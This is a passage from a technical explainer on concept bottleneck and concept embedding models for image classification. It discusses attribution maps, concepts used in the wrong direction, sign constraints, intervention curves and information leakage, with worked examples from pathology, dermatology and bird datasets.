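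A concept with a large attribution may not affect the predicted class, because class probabilities depend only on the differences between the class outputs. For example, a concept that adds 2 to all four outputs has an attribution of 2 for every class but doesn't change the prediction. To explain why a model chose "high-grade" over "low-grade", it is better to attribute the difference between those two outputs to the concepts.

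### A large attribution doesn't show that the model learned the concept

An attribution measures a vector's effect, whatever the vector contains. The ConceptM³oE map attributes all the influence of the "cellularity" vector to cellularity, even if some of it comes from other information about the slide. Kůr and colleagues stress that their guarantees cover only whether contributions add up to the output, and that the meaning of the concepts must be evaluated separately.

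The same problem can affect models with one number per concept. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied models that add a concept layer to an already trained network. They replaced the concept scores with random mixtures of the network's activations and still got competitive class accuracy. This can work because enough random mixtures let the label predictor reconstruct the original activations, much as two equations can determine two unknowns. An attribution map of such a model could show a large contribution from "curved beak" even though the score is unrelated to beaks.

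The attribution should therefore be read alongside the concept AUROC of the same branch. In the tissue map for ependymoma, the slide expert's largest attribution is 0.58, for cellularity, but this expert ranks slides by cellularity no better than chance. The vector affects the output, but there is no good reason to call that effect "cellularity". The concept name is better supported for mitotic activity in the redundancy expert, which has an attribution of 1.21 for low-grade tumours and ranks slides by mitotic activity fairly well. Even there, the AUROC evaluates only the displayed score, while the attribution measures the effect of the whole vector, so the effect could still come from other information in the vector.

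A concept can contribute a lot to a class even when its score is close to 0. Wang and colleagues link the high attribution of H3K27M for high-grade tumours to diffuse midline glioma, a tumour with the H3K27M mutation. But few tumours in the collection seem to have this mutation, so most of the high-grade slides in the average probably lack it. In their high-grade case study, H3K27M is among the six concepts with the highest contributions, although its score is 0.000. This is possible because the contribution is calculated from the concept's vector, and even the "absent" vector can contribute a lot, whereas weight times score would give 0.

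### Comparison with a neuropathologist

Wang and colleagues chose one correctly classified slide from each class and listed the concepts that contributed most to the prediction. They compared the model's score for each concept with the expected finding and added comments from an independent neuropathologist.

| Class | Matches | Mismatches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-grade | 5 of 6 | Mitotic activity: expected high, score 0.019 |
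| Low-grade | 6 of 6 | None |
| Ependymoma | 4 of 6 | Synaptophysin: expected high, score 0.023; Rosenthal fibres: expected low, score 0.576 |
| Non-glial | 5 of 5 | None |

The total is 20 matches out of 23, but some of them are weak. The high-grade table gives no expected value for H3K27M, and the paper counts it as a match because the neuropathologist commented that a negative result rules out a specific diagnosis. Rosenthal fibres count as "high" in both the low-grade case (0.611) and the ependymoma case (0.576), so one is a match and the other a mismatch, even though the scores are close.

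For three of the slides, the expected values are the textbook values for the class, not what the neuropathologist saw on the slide. A model that output only the typical concepts of the class would match them all.

The neuropathologist was more cautious than the match counts alone would suggest. For the ependymoma, the six concepts alone didn't justify the class. Experts mostly decide it from tissue structure, growth pattern and cell density, along with GFAP and INI1. For the non-glial tumour, the two most important findings were the absence of GFAP and synaptophysin, a marker of nerve cells. But these only narrow the diagnosis to high-grade or non-glial, and the other three concepts were helpful but not specific.

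The comparison also doesn't test whether the concepts pushed the output in the right direction. In the high-grade case, mitotic activity was one of the six most influential concepts despite its wrongly low score. If the low score counted against "high-grade", the label predictor used the concept correctly, but if it counted in favour, the predictor treated low mitotic activity as evidence of high grade. The absolute value of the attribution is the same either way. The paper states that the remaining evidence was enough to recover the correct class, but this is a guess, because it didn't test the prediction with mitotic activity removed.

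Four slides can show that the model sometimes gives an explanation that an expert finds reasonable, but not how often it does. Even if the slides had been chosen at random and the expert had fully accepted all four explanations, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be as low as 47%. The slides were also selected from correct classifications, so they provide no evidence about the model's explanations when it is wrong. Wang and colleagues go too far when they conclude from these slides that the predictions are "clinically faithful, not merely accurate".

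The neuropathologist's comments refer to the listed concepts, so the expert had evidently seen them, which makes agreement easier. Ancona and colleagues describe a related bias in which people tend to prefer explanations that match their expectations, even when others reflect the network more closely. A stronger test would use randomly chosen slides, including misclassified ones, and ask several experts to name the important findings before seeing the model's.

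Pang, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, came closer to this for white blood cells. A pathologist looked at 50 images, ten for each cell type, and ranked every concept's importance as high, middle or low. But they used the ranking to train the model, so its later agreement with the pathologist isn't independent evidence. They measured a concept's importance as the absolute change in class probability when its scores become 0, so training could reward a model for using an important concept in the wrong direction.

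## How can a concept be used in the wrong direction, and how is that detected?

A model uses a concept in the wrong direction if, for example, a blue-whitish veil lowers its predicted probability of melanoma. This can happen because the concept score is reversed, so that lesions with a veil get low scores, or because the score is right but the label predictor gives it a weight with the wrong sign.

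A negative weight can be correct. The absence of the glial marker GFAP is good evidence for a non-glial tumour, so the weight from GFAP to that class should be negative. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) interprets negative weights as a sign that the concept rarely occurs with the class in the training data.

The table shows how these cases look in an AUROC table and in a signed attribution map. A concept's contribution is its weight times the difference between the image's score and the average score.

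| Case | Concept AUROC | Weight | Contribution if present | Contribution if absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veil → melanoma, correct | high | + | + | − |
| Veil → melanoma, score reversed | well below 0.5 | + | − | + |
| Veil → melanoma, weight reversed | high | − | − | + |
| Veil → melanoma, both reversed | well below 0.5 | − | + | − |
| GFAP → non-glial, correct | high | − | − | + |

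AUROC can reveal a reversed score but not a reversed weight, because it is computed without the label predictor. The reversed veil weight and the correct GFAP weight give the same pattern in every column. To tell them apart, we need to know which direction an expert would expect.

The map can show a concept's absence as evidence only if it measures contributions relative to the concept's average score. Suppose GFAP has a weight of −3 for "non-glial" and an average score of 0.8, and a non-glial slide scores 0.05. Weight times score is −0.15, which looks like weak evidence against the correct class. Relative to the average, the contribution is −3 × (0.05 − 0.8) = +2.25, which is evidence for the correct class.

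Some attribution methods produce no negative values. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the class output among the inputs by working backwards through the network. In the maps of two CBMs whose scores lie between 0 and 1, only concepts predicted as present had relevance, and it was always positive. Such maps can't show a reversed weight or correct evidence from a concept's absence.

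### When the score is reversed

Training penalises reversed concept scores, so a reversal is more likely to appear on new images than on the training set. For example, the model that infers necrosis from tumour grade would have an AUROC of 0.20 for necrosis in a hospital where 20% of high-grade and 80% of low-grade tumours had necrosis. An AUROC below 0.5 can also be due to chance, as it may be for some of ConceptM³oE's experts, so the whole confidence interval should lie below 0.5 before anyone calls a score reversed. If someone coded "present" as 0 throughout a dataset, the AUROC would still look excellent, because the test labels would contain the same mistake.

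If the score is already reversed on the training images, a label predictor trained sequentially or jointly can adapt to the reversal, but one trained independently can't. If the lesion with 3.7 checklist points had a veil score of 0.2 instead of 0.8, the veil would contribute 0.4 points instead of 1.6. The pigment network and the streaks would still contribute 2.1 points, so the total would be 2.5, below the melanoma threshold of 3.

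| What the label predictor learned from | Points for the veil | Total with a veil score of 0.2 | Total after correcting it to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True labels | 2 × score | 2.5, not melanoma | 4.1, melanoma |
| Reversed scores | 2 − 2 × score | 3.7, melanoma | 2.1, not melanoma |

With the adapted label predictor, the two reversals cancel and the diagnosis is right. But a dermatologist who sees an obvious veil next to a score of 0.2 will correct the score, which makes the diagnosis wrong. The problem shows up in the concept AUROC but not in class accuracy or in the signed map, which is the same as for a correct model.

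### How correlated concepts flip a sign

A concept that is more common in a class can still get a negative weight for it. Suppose a linear model predicts high grade from mitotic activity and cellularity, with all three quantities scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Mitotic activity correlates with grade at 0.6, cellularity correlates with grade at 0.4, and the two concepts correlate with each other at 0.8. With the best-fitting weights, the model's errors are uncorrelated with both concepts, which gives two equations:

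$$0.6 = w_{\text{mit}} + 0.8\,w_{\text{cell}}$$

$$0.4 = 0.8\,w_{\text{mit}} + w_{\text{cell}}$$

Their solution is

$$w_{\text{mit}} = \frac{0.6 - 0.8 \times 0.4}{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.78, \qquad w_{\text{cell}} = \frac{0.4 - 0.8 \times 0.6}{1 - 0.8^2} = -0.22$$

If cellularity were related to grade only through mitotic activity, their correlation would be 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The actual correlation is 0.40, so the model gives cellularity a negative weight.

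This sign is fragile. If cellularity correlated with grade at 0.5 instead of 0.4, its weight would be +0.06. The reason is easiest to see from the sum and difference of the weights:

$$w_{\text{mit}} + w_{\text{cell}} = \frac{0.6 + 0.4}{1 + 0.8} = 0.56, \qquad w_{\text{mit}} - w_{\text{cell}} = \frac{0.6 - 0.4}{1 - 0.8} = 1.0$$

Dividing by 0.2 multiplies both the small difference between the two correlations and any sampling error in it by five. With 199 slides, the 95% interval for the cellularity weight runs from about −0.41 to −0.04. With 50 slides, it runs from −0.60 to 0.15, so the weight's sign is uncertain.

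Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, analyse the same mechanism for any number of features. When many features are nearly the same, their weights can alternate between large positive and large negative values, even if the model predicts new data well. A common remedy is ridge regression, which penalises large weights. In the example, a ridge penalty of 0.2 brings the cellularity weight to exactly 0 and reduces the share of the variation in grade that the model explains only from 38% to 35%. A stronger penalty makes the weight positive. The weight's sign can therefore depend on a training setting that hardly affects accuracy, which is one reason Sharma and colleagues advise caution with ridge weights too.

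*Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) includes a likely example of a concept used in the wrong direction, from an image classifier given a photograph of an electric ray. For one class, "blue dotted ray skin" has a weight of +0.68 and "dotted ray skin" has a weight of −0.72. For this photograph, they contribute +1.67 and −0.93 to the class output. Dotted skin therefore counts both for and against the class, perhaps because the pair separates blue dots from dots of other colours.

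### Is the negative weight an error?

The weight of −0.22 correctly describes the data. Among slides with equal mitotic activity, those with higher cellularity tend to be of lower grade. This could be a real effect, for instance if some low-grade tumours are dense but have few dividing cells. A pathologist who says that dense tumours are more often high-grade is also right, because that statement doesn't hold mitotic activity fixed.

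Testing one concept at a time can't show whether a classifier uses it in the wrong direction. Such tests can't separate a concept's own contribution from that of correlated concepts, according to *ICON decomposition* (2026). In the paper's example, which uses photographs of celebrities, beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The directions that represent the two concepts inside a network are nearly the same, so steering an image generator towards "necktie" also adds facial hair.

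A more useful check is to refit the label predictor on the true concept labels. If cellularity still has a negative weight, the effect comes from the data. If the weight is negative only when the predictor is fit on the model's scores, the likely cause is the encoder's errors or leaked information.

Sharma and colleagues set a stricter standard for interpretation, requiring weights to be stable across datasets and similar features to have weights of the same sign and comparable size. By that standard, a reliably estimated −0.22 could still be unsuitable as an explanation. The standard seems too strict if the reader knows that the other concepts are held fixed, but an attribution map rarely makes that clear.

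Even when a concept's conditional effect is correct, a person who corrects only that concept can move the output in the wrong direction. Suppose a blurred slide leads the model to score both concepts at 0 (the average) when both should be 1. Correcting cellularity alone lowers the high-grade output by 0.22, although the slide is more suspicious than the original scores indicated. Correcting both concepts raises the output by 0.56.

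### Testing signs against experts' expectations

The direct test starts with experts who haven't seen the model. For each concept and class, they write down whether they expect the concept to count for the class, against it or neither. The question should specify what stays fixed, as in "If two slides differ only in cellularity, is the denser one more likely to be high-grade?" Concept-class pairs on which the experts disagree can't be used to find errors.

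The next step is to set one concept to "absent" and then to "present" on each test image, leave the others alone, and record how the class output changes relative to the other classes. In a linear concept bottleneck model, this change is the same for every image. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, write the effect of a correction as

$$D_j = (c_j - q_j)\,w_j$$

where $q_j$ is the predicted probability of concept *j*, $c_j$ is its true value and $w_j$ is its weight. With a weight of 2, correcting a veil score from 0.8 to 1 adds 0.4 points.

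In a concept embedding model, the effect also depends on the image, so the average could have the expected sign even if the effect is in the wrong direction for many images. It's therefore important to report the share of images with a wrong-direction effect. If 12 of 60 images have one, that share is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 32%.

The intervals for average effects should come from resampling patients and, if possible, from retraining the model on resampled data, since the weights of correlated concepts vary most between training sets. Lai and colleagues' intervals for breast-ultrasound models account for the choice of test images but not for retraining. Some apparent errors will be due to chance. Among 40 concept–class pairs with no real effect, about one would have a 95% interval entirely on the wrong side of zero.

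The signed contributions and the AUROC are worth checking alongside the interventions. If the AUROC is reliably below 0.5, the score needs fixing first. If it is close to 0.5, the sign of the response is weak evidence about the named concept. If it is high but the response has the wrong sign, the refit on true labels can help find the cause.

The test should check whether correcting a concept moves the prediction in the expected direction, not whether the prediction improves. Lai and colleagues show a benign breast lesion for which correcting the shape or margin improved the predictions of two models, while correcting the calcifications (small calcium deposits) made both worse. Calcifications can be a sign of cancer, so if the correction marked suspicious ones as present, a higher malignancy score would be expected even though the lesion was benign.

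Average improvements are also a poor guide to individual weights. On CUB, Lai and colleagues trained two versions of the weights from 50 concepts to 200 species, one with a penalty on harmful corrections and one without, keeping the concept scores the same. After they rescaled the responses to corrections, correcting one concept had nearly the same average effect in both versions. But a typical concept's 200 weights in one version had a cosine similarity of only 0.44 with its weights in the other, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction.

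### How common are wrong signs?

There seem to be no published counts of how often a supervised concept in a medical or bird model shifts the class score in the opposite direction from what an expert wrote. The closest evidence is indirect and too limited to show whether wrong signs are rare or common. The ray-skin example covers one class, in a model that learned its concepts without concept labels. The calcification example is a single image and may not involve a wrong sign. ConceptM³oE's published map contains only absolute values, so it doesn't show signs.

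Existing datasets would allow a first estimate with little work. In Derm7pt, all seven checklist criteria should count towards melanoma, so a linear model trained on it has seven weights whose signs can be checked. On CUB, the species' attribute lists could provide expected signs for all 112 × 200 = 22,400 attribute-species pairs. Some mismatches would be reasonable, though, because an attribute that a species shares with all its look-alikes doesn't help to tell them apart.

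### Building expected signs into training

Sign constraints can also prevent wrong signs during training. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) describes constraints that keep some weights at or above zero, keep others at or below zero, and leave the rest free. If the expected signs are correct, the constraints may improve accuracy. In the cellularity example, forbidding a negative weight sets it to 0, and the share of variation explained falls only from 38% to 36%.

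A softer method is to penalise violations. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Neuropsychiatric Diagnosis via Concept-Guided Graph Neural Networks*, do this in ConceptNeuro, which diagnoses psychiatric disorders from networks of brain activity, not from photographs. A typical concept is "hyperconnectivity between amygdala and prefrontal cortex". Each concept *c* can have an expected direction $\delta_c$, which is +1 for increased connectivity and −1 for reduced connectivity, and the penalty is

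$$\lambda_{\text{dir}} \sum_{c}\sum_{j}\left[\max(0,\,-\delta_c W_{j,c})\right]^2$$

where $W_{j,c}$ is the weight from concept *c* to class *j*. If the expected direction is +1, a weight of −0.5 adds 0.25 to the sum and a weight of +0.5 adds nothing.

The formula uses the same expected sign for every class, so it can miss a concept used in the wrong direction. Suppose a concept with direction +1 has a weight of 1 for the disorder and 3 for "healthy". The penalty is zero, but a higher concept score makes "healthy" more likely. A separate expected sign for each concept and class would fix this. Even then, a higher score wouldn't necessarily mean stronger connectivity, because the score is a similarity between two learned vectors.

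*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (2024) imposes similar knowledge on concept bottleneck models for medical images, training them with a loss term that pulls the weights towards known associations between concepts and diagnoses.

Pang and colleagues trained their models to match a pathologist's ranking of the concepts, but their method controls only the size of a concept's effect, not its sign. The added loss is |1 − ΔY| for a highly important concept and |ΔY| for an unimportant one, where ΔY is the absolute change in a class probability when the concept is removed. If granule colour is ranked highly important, the loss is 0.2 whether removing it lowers the probability of an eosinophil (a type of white blood cell) from 0.9 to 0.1 or raises it from 0.1 to 0.9.

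The method did improve classification on images from other sources. The table gives one model's macro-F1 (out of 100) on two outside collections of white blood cell images.

| Importance ranking used in training | Scirep | RaabinWBC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.3 | 54.5 |
| Random | 67.4 | 52.7 |
| Pathologist's | 70.5 | 58.4 |

The random ranking brought little or no benefit, so the extra loss term alone doesn't explain the gain. The 95% intervals are wide, about ±3 to ±6 points both for the models without a ranking and for those with the pathologist's ranking. But expert knowledge raised F1 by 1 to 8 points in all 18 comparisons on outside data, across blood-cell and skin images. On images from the original sources, it never lowered F1 by more than 0.3 points.

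### What a wrong constraint costs

A constraint can do harm if the expected sign is wrong. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with their fictional robots, whose true rule they know. Five features, such as a round head, add 6 points each and pointy feet add 8, while knees subtract 3 and elbows subtract 2. A robot with more than 16.5 points is almost always a "Glorp", and one with fewer is almost always a "Drent". Knees can decide the type, since a robot with three of the 6-point features, flat feet and no elbows has 18 points without knees but 15 with them.

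The researchers required the weight on knees to be positive or zero, and training set it to 0. They argue that a practitioner could plausibly choose this constraint, because both types of robot can have knees and the model can't detect knees better than chance in the small images. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%. On test images, the constrained model was more accurate before any corrections, because it no longer used an effectively random guess about the knees.

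Correcting all the concepts raised the unconstrained model's accuracy by about 8 points but the constrained model's by only 1 to 2, which left the constrained model less accurate. Knees were the concept that most often needed correcting, and correcting them had no effect in the constrained model. An accuracy check before deployment would have favoured the constrained model. The experiment tested one deliberately wrong constraint, so it doesn't measure whatever harm a correct one might do.

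Experts can also remove a suspect concept. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) argue that correcting individual predictions can't repair a model that systematically reasons differently from an expert, since the same fault will recur on other images. In their method, an expert marks unwanted concepts, such as the background in bird photographs. The method then retrains the model, giving more weight to images that break the unwanted association, such as waterbirds on grass. This raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images by up to 26%. Retraining matters because the remaining concepts may still contain information about the removed one. However, the expert can only keep or remove a concept for all classes at once, so the method can't keep cellularity but reverse the sign of its weight for a single diagnosis.

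## What do interventions show, and is leakage always harmful?

Changing one concept at a time shows the direction of its effect. An intervention curve shows whether the class predictions become more accurate as a user corrects more and more concepts. Koh and colleagues introduced this test for concept bottleneck models, with the dataset's labels standing in for a human expert. For the knee X-rays, the steps are:

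1. Measure the model's error on the test images using its own concept scores.
2. Choose an order for the ten concepts. Koh and colleagues used the validation set to fix one order for all images.
3. Replace the score for the first concept with its true value on every image, leave the other scores alone, and recompute the grades.
4. Keep that correction, add the next one, and continue until all ten concepts have their true values.
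5. Plot the error, or the accuracy, against the number of corrected concepts.

Correcting just two concepts lowered the typical error from over 0.4 grade steps to about 0.3.

The bird photographs need two changes to this procedure. First, many of CUB's concepts describe the same property, such as a red wing and a black wing, so one correction replaces the whole group. Second, the sequential and joint models pass logits to the label predictor, and a concept label of 1 has no finite logit. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the concept's training logits for "present" and the 5th for "absent". This choice may weaken the corrections. A joint model that passed probabilities to the label predictor had a higher species error before any corrections (22.4% against 19.9%) but benefited more from them.

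A rising curve means the label predictor makes good use of true concept values. A flat curve is ambiguous, because the scores may already have been right, the class may not depend on them, or the corrections may break as many predictions as they fix. A falling curve means the label predictor relied on something in the model's scores that the true values lack. This happened on the knee X-rays when Koh and colleagues gave the concept loss a weight of only 0.01 in joint training.

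The right-hand end of an intervention curve on CUB needs careful interpretation. When concept labels are class-level, correcting all 112 concepts gives the model the attribute list for the bird's species, which is nearly the same as telling it the species.

Average accuracy can also rise while some predictions get worse. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), corrections raised accuracy on CUB from 76.5% to 83.2%. They fixed 60.7% of the errors but made 9.9% of the right predictions wrong. On CUB's 5,794 test images, that is about 827 errors fixed and 439 new ones introduced.

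### The intervention score

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, by Parisini and colleagues, reduces the end of the curve to one number, the intervention score:

$$S_{\text{int}} = A_{\text{ref}} - A_{\text{corrected}}$$

$A_{\text{corrected}}$ is the model's class accuracy after all its concepts are set to their true values. $A_{\text{ref}}$ is the accuracy of a label predictor of the same kind trained directly on the true concepts. The reference is needed because even a perfect model can't reach 100% if it has too few concepts for the task.

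The leaky model from earlier gives melanomas veil scores of 0.91 or 0.11 and other lesions 0.90 or 0.10, and it classifies all 100 lesions correctly. Correction turns every score into 1 or 0, which removes the second decimal that separated melanomas from other lesions. If the label predictor then answers "not melanoma" every time, it is right for 50 lesions. A predictor trained on the true labels is right for 80, so the intervention score is 0.30. But if the leaky model's predictor answers "melanoma" for a score of 1 and "not melanoma" for 0, it is also right for 80. The intervention score is then 0, even though accuracy has fallen by 20 points, so the whole curve is worth looking at as well as the score.

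Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models that score equally well on the usual measures. TabularToy is a small artificial dataset of numbers, dSprites contains drawings of single shapes, and Shapes3D contains simple rendered scenes. λ is the weight of the concept loss.

| Dataset | Model | Concept AUROC | Class accuracy | Intervention score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabularToy | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 0.992 | 99.0% | 0.000 |
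| TabularToy | Logits, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logits, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 96.5% | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logits, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| Shapes3D | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 100% | 0.000 |
| Shapes3D | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 100% | 0.674 |

The last model ranks every concept perfectly and classifies every image correctly, but its accuracy drops to about 33% when it is given the true concepts. The AUROCs are nearly identical to the concept accuracies in the same paper, so the researchers may have calculated them from rounded scores, which would make AUROC look less sensitive than it is. Rounding doesn't affect the Shapes3D pair, because their concept accuracy is also 1.000, so the unrounded scores must rank the images perfectly too.

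Parisini and colleagues conclude that the test has perfect specificity but poor sensitivity, meaning that a poor response to corrections always indicates leakage, but a good response doesn't rule it out. The second claim is convincing because a label predictor may ignore leaked information, or the benefit of fixing real concept errors may outweigh the loss of leaked information.

The first half is slightly too strong, because the curve can fall without leakage. Suppose an encoder gives 0.5 to every lesion with a veil and 0 to every lesion without one, and scores the pigment network and the streaks the same way. A label predictor trained on these scores would double the checklist's weights, so that a veil still adds 2 points. If a dermatologist corrects the veil score to 1, it adds 4 points, enough for a diagnosis of melanoma on its own. The curve falls even though the scores contain exactly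 the same information as the true concepts. A falling curve therefore proves a mismatch between the model's scores and the true values. Leakage is the most likely cause when the scores are already close to 0 and 1.

### Why a good curve proves little for a CEM

Correcting a concept in a concept embedding model (CEM) doesn't remove leaked information, because the vector that the correction selects also comes from the image and can still encode the diagnosis. Parisini and colleagues found CEMs with intervention scores near 0 despite severe leakage, so they reject these scores as a measure of interpretability for CEMs.

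CEM training also randomly replaces some concept scores with true labels to prepare the model for interventions. This could itself cause leakage, because the network may learn to put more class information into whichever vector matches the true label. A correction would then raise accuracy by selecting the more informative vector, regardless of what the concept means. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They detected it on TabularToy but not on dSprites or Shapes3D. On TabularToy, it was stronger in CEMs trained with more frequent replacements and a higher concept weight.

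### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that CEMs leak, but doesn't think this makes them worse. Because real concept sets are normally incomplete, an accurate label predictor needs information from the image that even correct concept values can't supply. Using this information is leakage by definition, and he calls it benign under two conditions. Sufficiency means the rest of the representation supplies what the concepts lack. Localisation means each concept's own information stays in the part that a correction changes.

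His training objective adds a third term to the usual two:

$$L = L_Y + \lambda_C L_C + \lambda_{\text{int}} L_{\text{int}}, \qquad L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(y \mid c, r)\right]$$

$L_{\text{int}}$ is the class loss when all the concepts have their true values *c*, and *r* is whatever else the label predictor receives from the image. With the best possible label predictor, this loss equals

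$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C)$$

The data fix the first term, so training can lower the loss only by making *r* more informative about the part of the class that the concepts leave open. This gives sufficiency, but the formula does not guarantee localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that networks prefer simple solutions, and using a concept value where it is supplied is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

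He tested this on a version of CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. The main model is a hybrid CBM, which adds unnamed units (here 500) to the bottleneck. He compared it with an independent CBM, which has little leakage. The last column shows the average number of a species' five largest weights that a model shares with an independent CBM.

| Model | Species accuracy | Concept AUROC (× 100) | Shared top-five weights |
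| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent CBM | 47.6% | 93.90 | 4.45 (second training run) |
| Hybrid CBM with $L_{\text{int}}$ | 73.3% | 93.65 | 4.31 |
| Hybrid CBM without $L_{\text{int}}$ | – | – | 2.01 |

The hybrid model is 26 points more accurate, predicts the concepts about as well, and gives its largest weights to nearly the same concepts. It also responds better to corrections. On this dataset, the curves for large hybrid CBMs, joint CBMs with logits and CEMs without practice corrections rose only with the new term. The term increased a CEM's training time by about 10%.

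The $L_{\text{int}}$ term can make units predict concepts without a concept loss. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with no concept loss, but overwrote 22 of its units with the true concept values when computing $L_{\text{int}}$. After training, when they were not overwritten, those units predicted their concepts with a mean AUROC of 0.81.

The pattern held on four more datasets, with one exception. When given 9 of the 85 concepts in a collection of animal photographs, joint CBMs trained with $L_{\text{int}}$ started out more accurate than independent ones but lost accuracy as their concepts were corrected. Leakage can be benign only if the extra information survives correction, but an ordinary CBM can store that information only in its concept scores, so every correction overwrites some of it.

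The weight comparison offers limited reassurance because it shows only which weights are largest. The overlap stayed close when he compared more or fewer than five weights, but hundreds of small weights on unnamed units can still add up to more than a few large ones. After several corrections, the hybrid model is more accurate than the independent CBM is with all 22 concepts corrected, so part of its accuracy must come from outside the concepts. The hybrid model identifies many birds that the independent CBM can't, even though their largest weights are similar.

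Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete concept set. This conflates explaining a bird's species with explaining a model's prediction. Twenty-two concepts can't explain why a bird is a particular species of sparrow, but they can fully explain why an independent CBM predicted that species, because its label predictor receives nothing else. However, more than half of that model's predictions are wrong.

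### When users correct only some of the concepts

$L_{\text{int}}$ trains the model for the case where every concept is right, but a doctor may have time to check only three. Partial corrections can do harm even without leakage. Suppose a lesion has a veil but no atypical network and no streaks, so it has 2 checklist points and isn't a melanoma. The model scores the network at 0.6, the veil at 0.3 and the streaks at 0, which gives 1.8 points and the right diagnosis. Correcting only the veil removes the error that offset the network error, so the total rises to 3.2 and the diagnosis changes to melanoma. Correcting the network as well brings the total back to 2.

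Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, studied how often this happens on average. The team includes Espinosa Zarlenga as well as Christopher Banerji, one of Parisini's co-authors. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts *S* as the change in the average class loss *R*:

$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_{\varnothing}$$

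A positive value means that the corrections made the predictions worse. Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions provably don't prevent this. A model can satisfy localisation exactly and sufficiency arbitrarily closely, and correcting its concepts can still raise the loss by any amount. The conditions describe what information the representation contains, but they don't determine how the label predictor reacts when a concept score is corrected and the rest of the representation, which may have adapted to the old score, stays the same.

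Their remedy is another loss term, which penalises any single correction that makes things worse:

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\ \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\right)\right]$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the class loss on an image after correcting the concepts in *S*, and *i* is one more concept. Training draws the sets at random. The penalty can't change the concept scores, so the model can't reduce it by predicting concepts differently.

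For the main experiment, the researchers drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts from CUB's 312 instance-level attributes. They trained three hybrid CBMs on each set and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders.

| | Neither term | $L_{\text{int}}$ | $L_{\text{int}}$ and $L_{\text{mono}}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm after correcting everything | 0.0198 | −0.0019 | – |
| Largest harm along the way | – | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
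| Orders with harm at some point | – | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Species accuracy | 77.9% | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Concept error (mean squared) | 0.141 | 0.156 | 0.146 |

With $L_{\text{int}}$ alone, correcting everything helps slightly, but 91.2% of correction orders pass through a stage where the average loss is higher than with no corrections. That percentage makes the problem look worse than it is, because it counts any rise, however small. The largest rise was typically about a quarter of the harm that full correction did in models trained with neither term. A higher loss also doesn't necessarily change the predicted species. Even so, half of the orders are still harmful at some point when both terms are used.

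Harm was more common when the concept set left more of the species unexplained. The same link appeared in simulated data with five listed concepts, where the researchers could check all 120 correction orders. With neither term, 84% of these orders were harmful at some point. Verghese and colleagues conclude that leakage should count as benign only if the model behaves well after every partial correction a user might make. Their random orders only roughly approximate what users would do, since a doctor would probably correct the most obvious mistakes first.

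### Telling a bad model from bad data

On real datasets, a disappointing curve could be the fault of the model, the concept set or the labels. The fictional robots of Skirzyński and colleagues help to separate these causes because the researchers wrote the rule that determines each robot's type. The task imitates decision support, where an expert can check every body part but can't easily tell the type without the model. Its measure of success is the gain over a black-box network:

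$$\text{Gain} = A_{\text{after corrections}} - A_{\text{black box}}$$

The black box classifies 88% of the robots correctly, so a concept model has to beat 88% to be worth an expert's time. The training images show only six of the ten foot shapes in the test images. The "true" concept set contains the seven concepts in the rule, including whether the feet are pointed. The "discovered" set contains the concepts an annotator would list after seeing the training images, with each of the six foot shapes as a separate concept. The table gives accuracy in percent when every correction is right.

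| Concepts | Model | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | CBM | 84.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| True | CEM | 84.2 | 87.8 | 89.3 | 89.2 |
| True | Probabilistic CBM | 86.8 | 87.2 | 88.2 | 90.2 |
| True | Energy-based CBM | 87.3 | 85.0 | 85.4 | 91.0 |
| Discovered | CBM | 77.6 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| Discovered | CEM | 85.8 | 88.0 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| Discovered | Probabilistic CBM | 86.1 | 84.7 | 83.3 | 86.1 |
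| Discovered | Energy-based CBM | 74.0 | 72.5 | 74.5 | 84.3 |

When given the true concepts, the plain CBM gains about 4 points of accuracy over the black box, and a single correction produces nearly all of that gain. The energy-based CBM loses 2 points after one correction but ends up ahead after all of them. Verghese and colleagues warn about this kind of dip.

With the discovered concepts, no model clearly beats the black box. The plain CBM fails because four in ten test robots have feet that match none of the listed shapes, so correcting the concepts cannot specify whether those feet are pointed. With every concept corrected, the CBM classifies 77% of these robots and 92% of the others correctly.

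The other three models receive extra information from the image and could in principle make up for the missing concept. Their failures come from the architecture:

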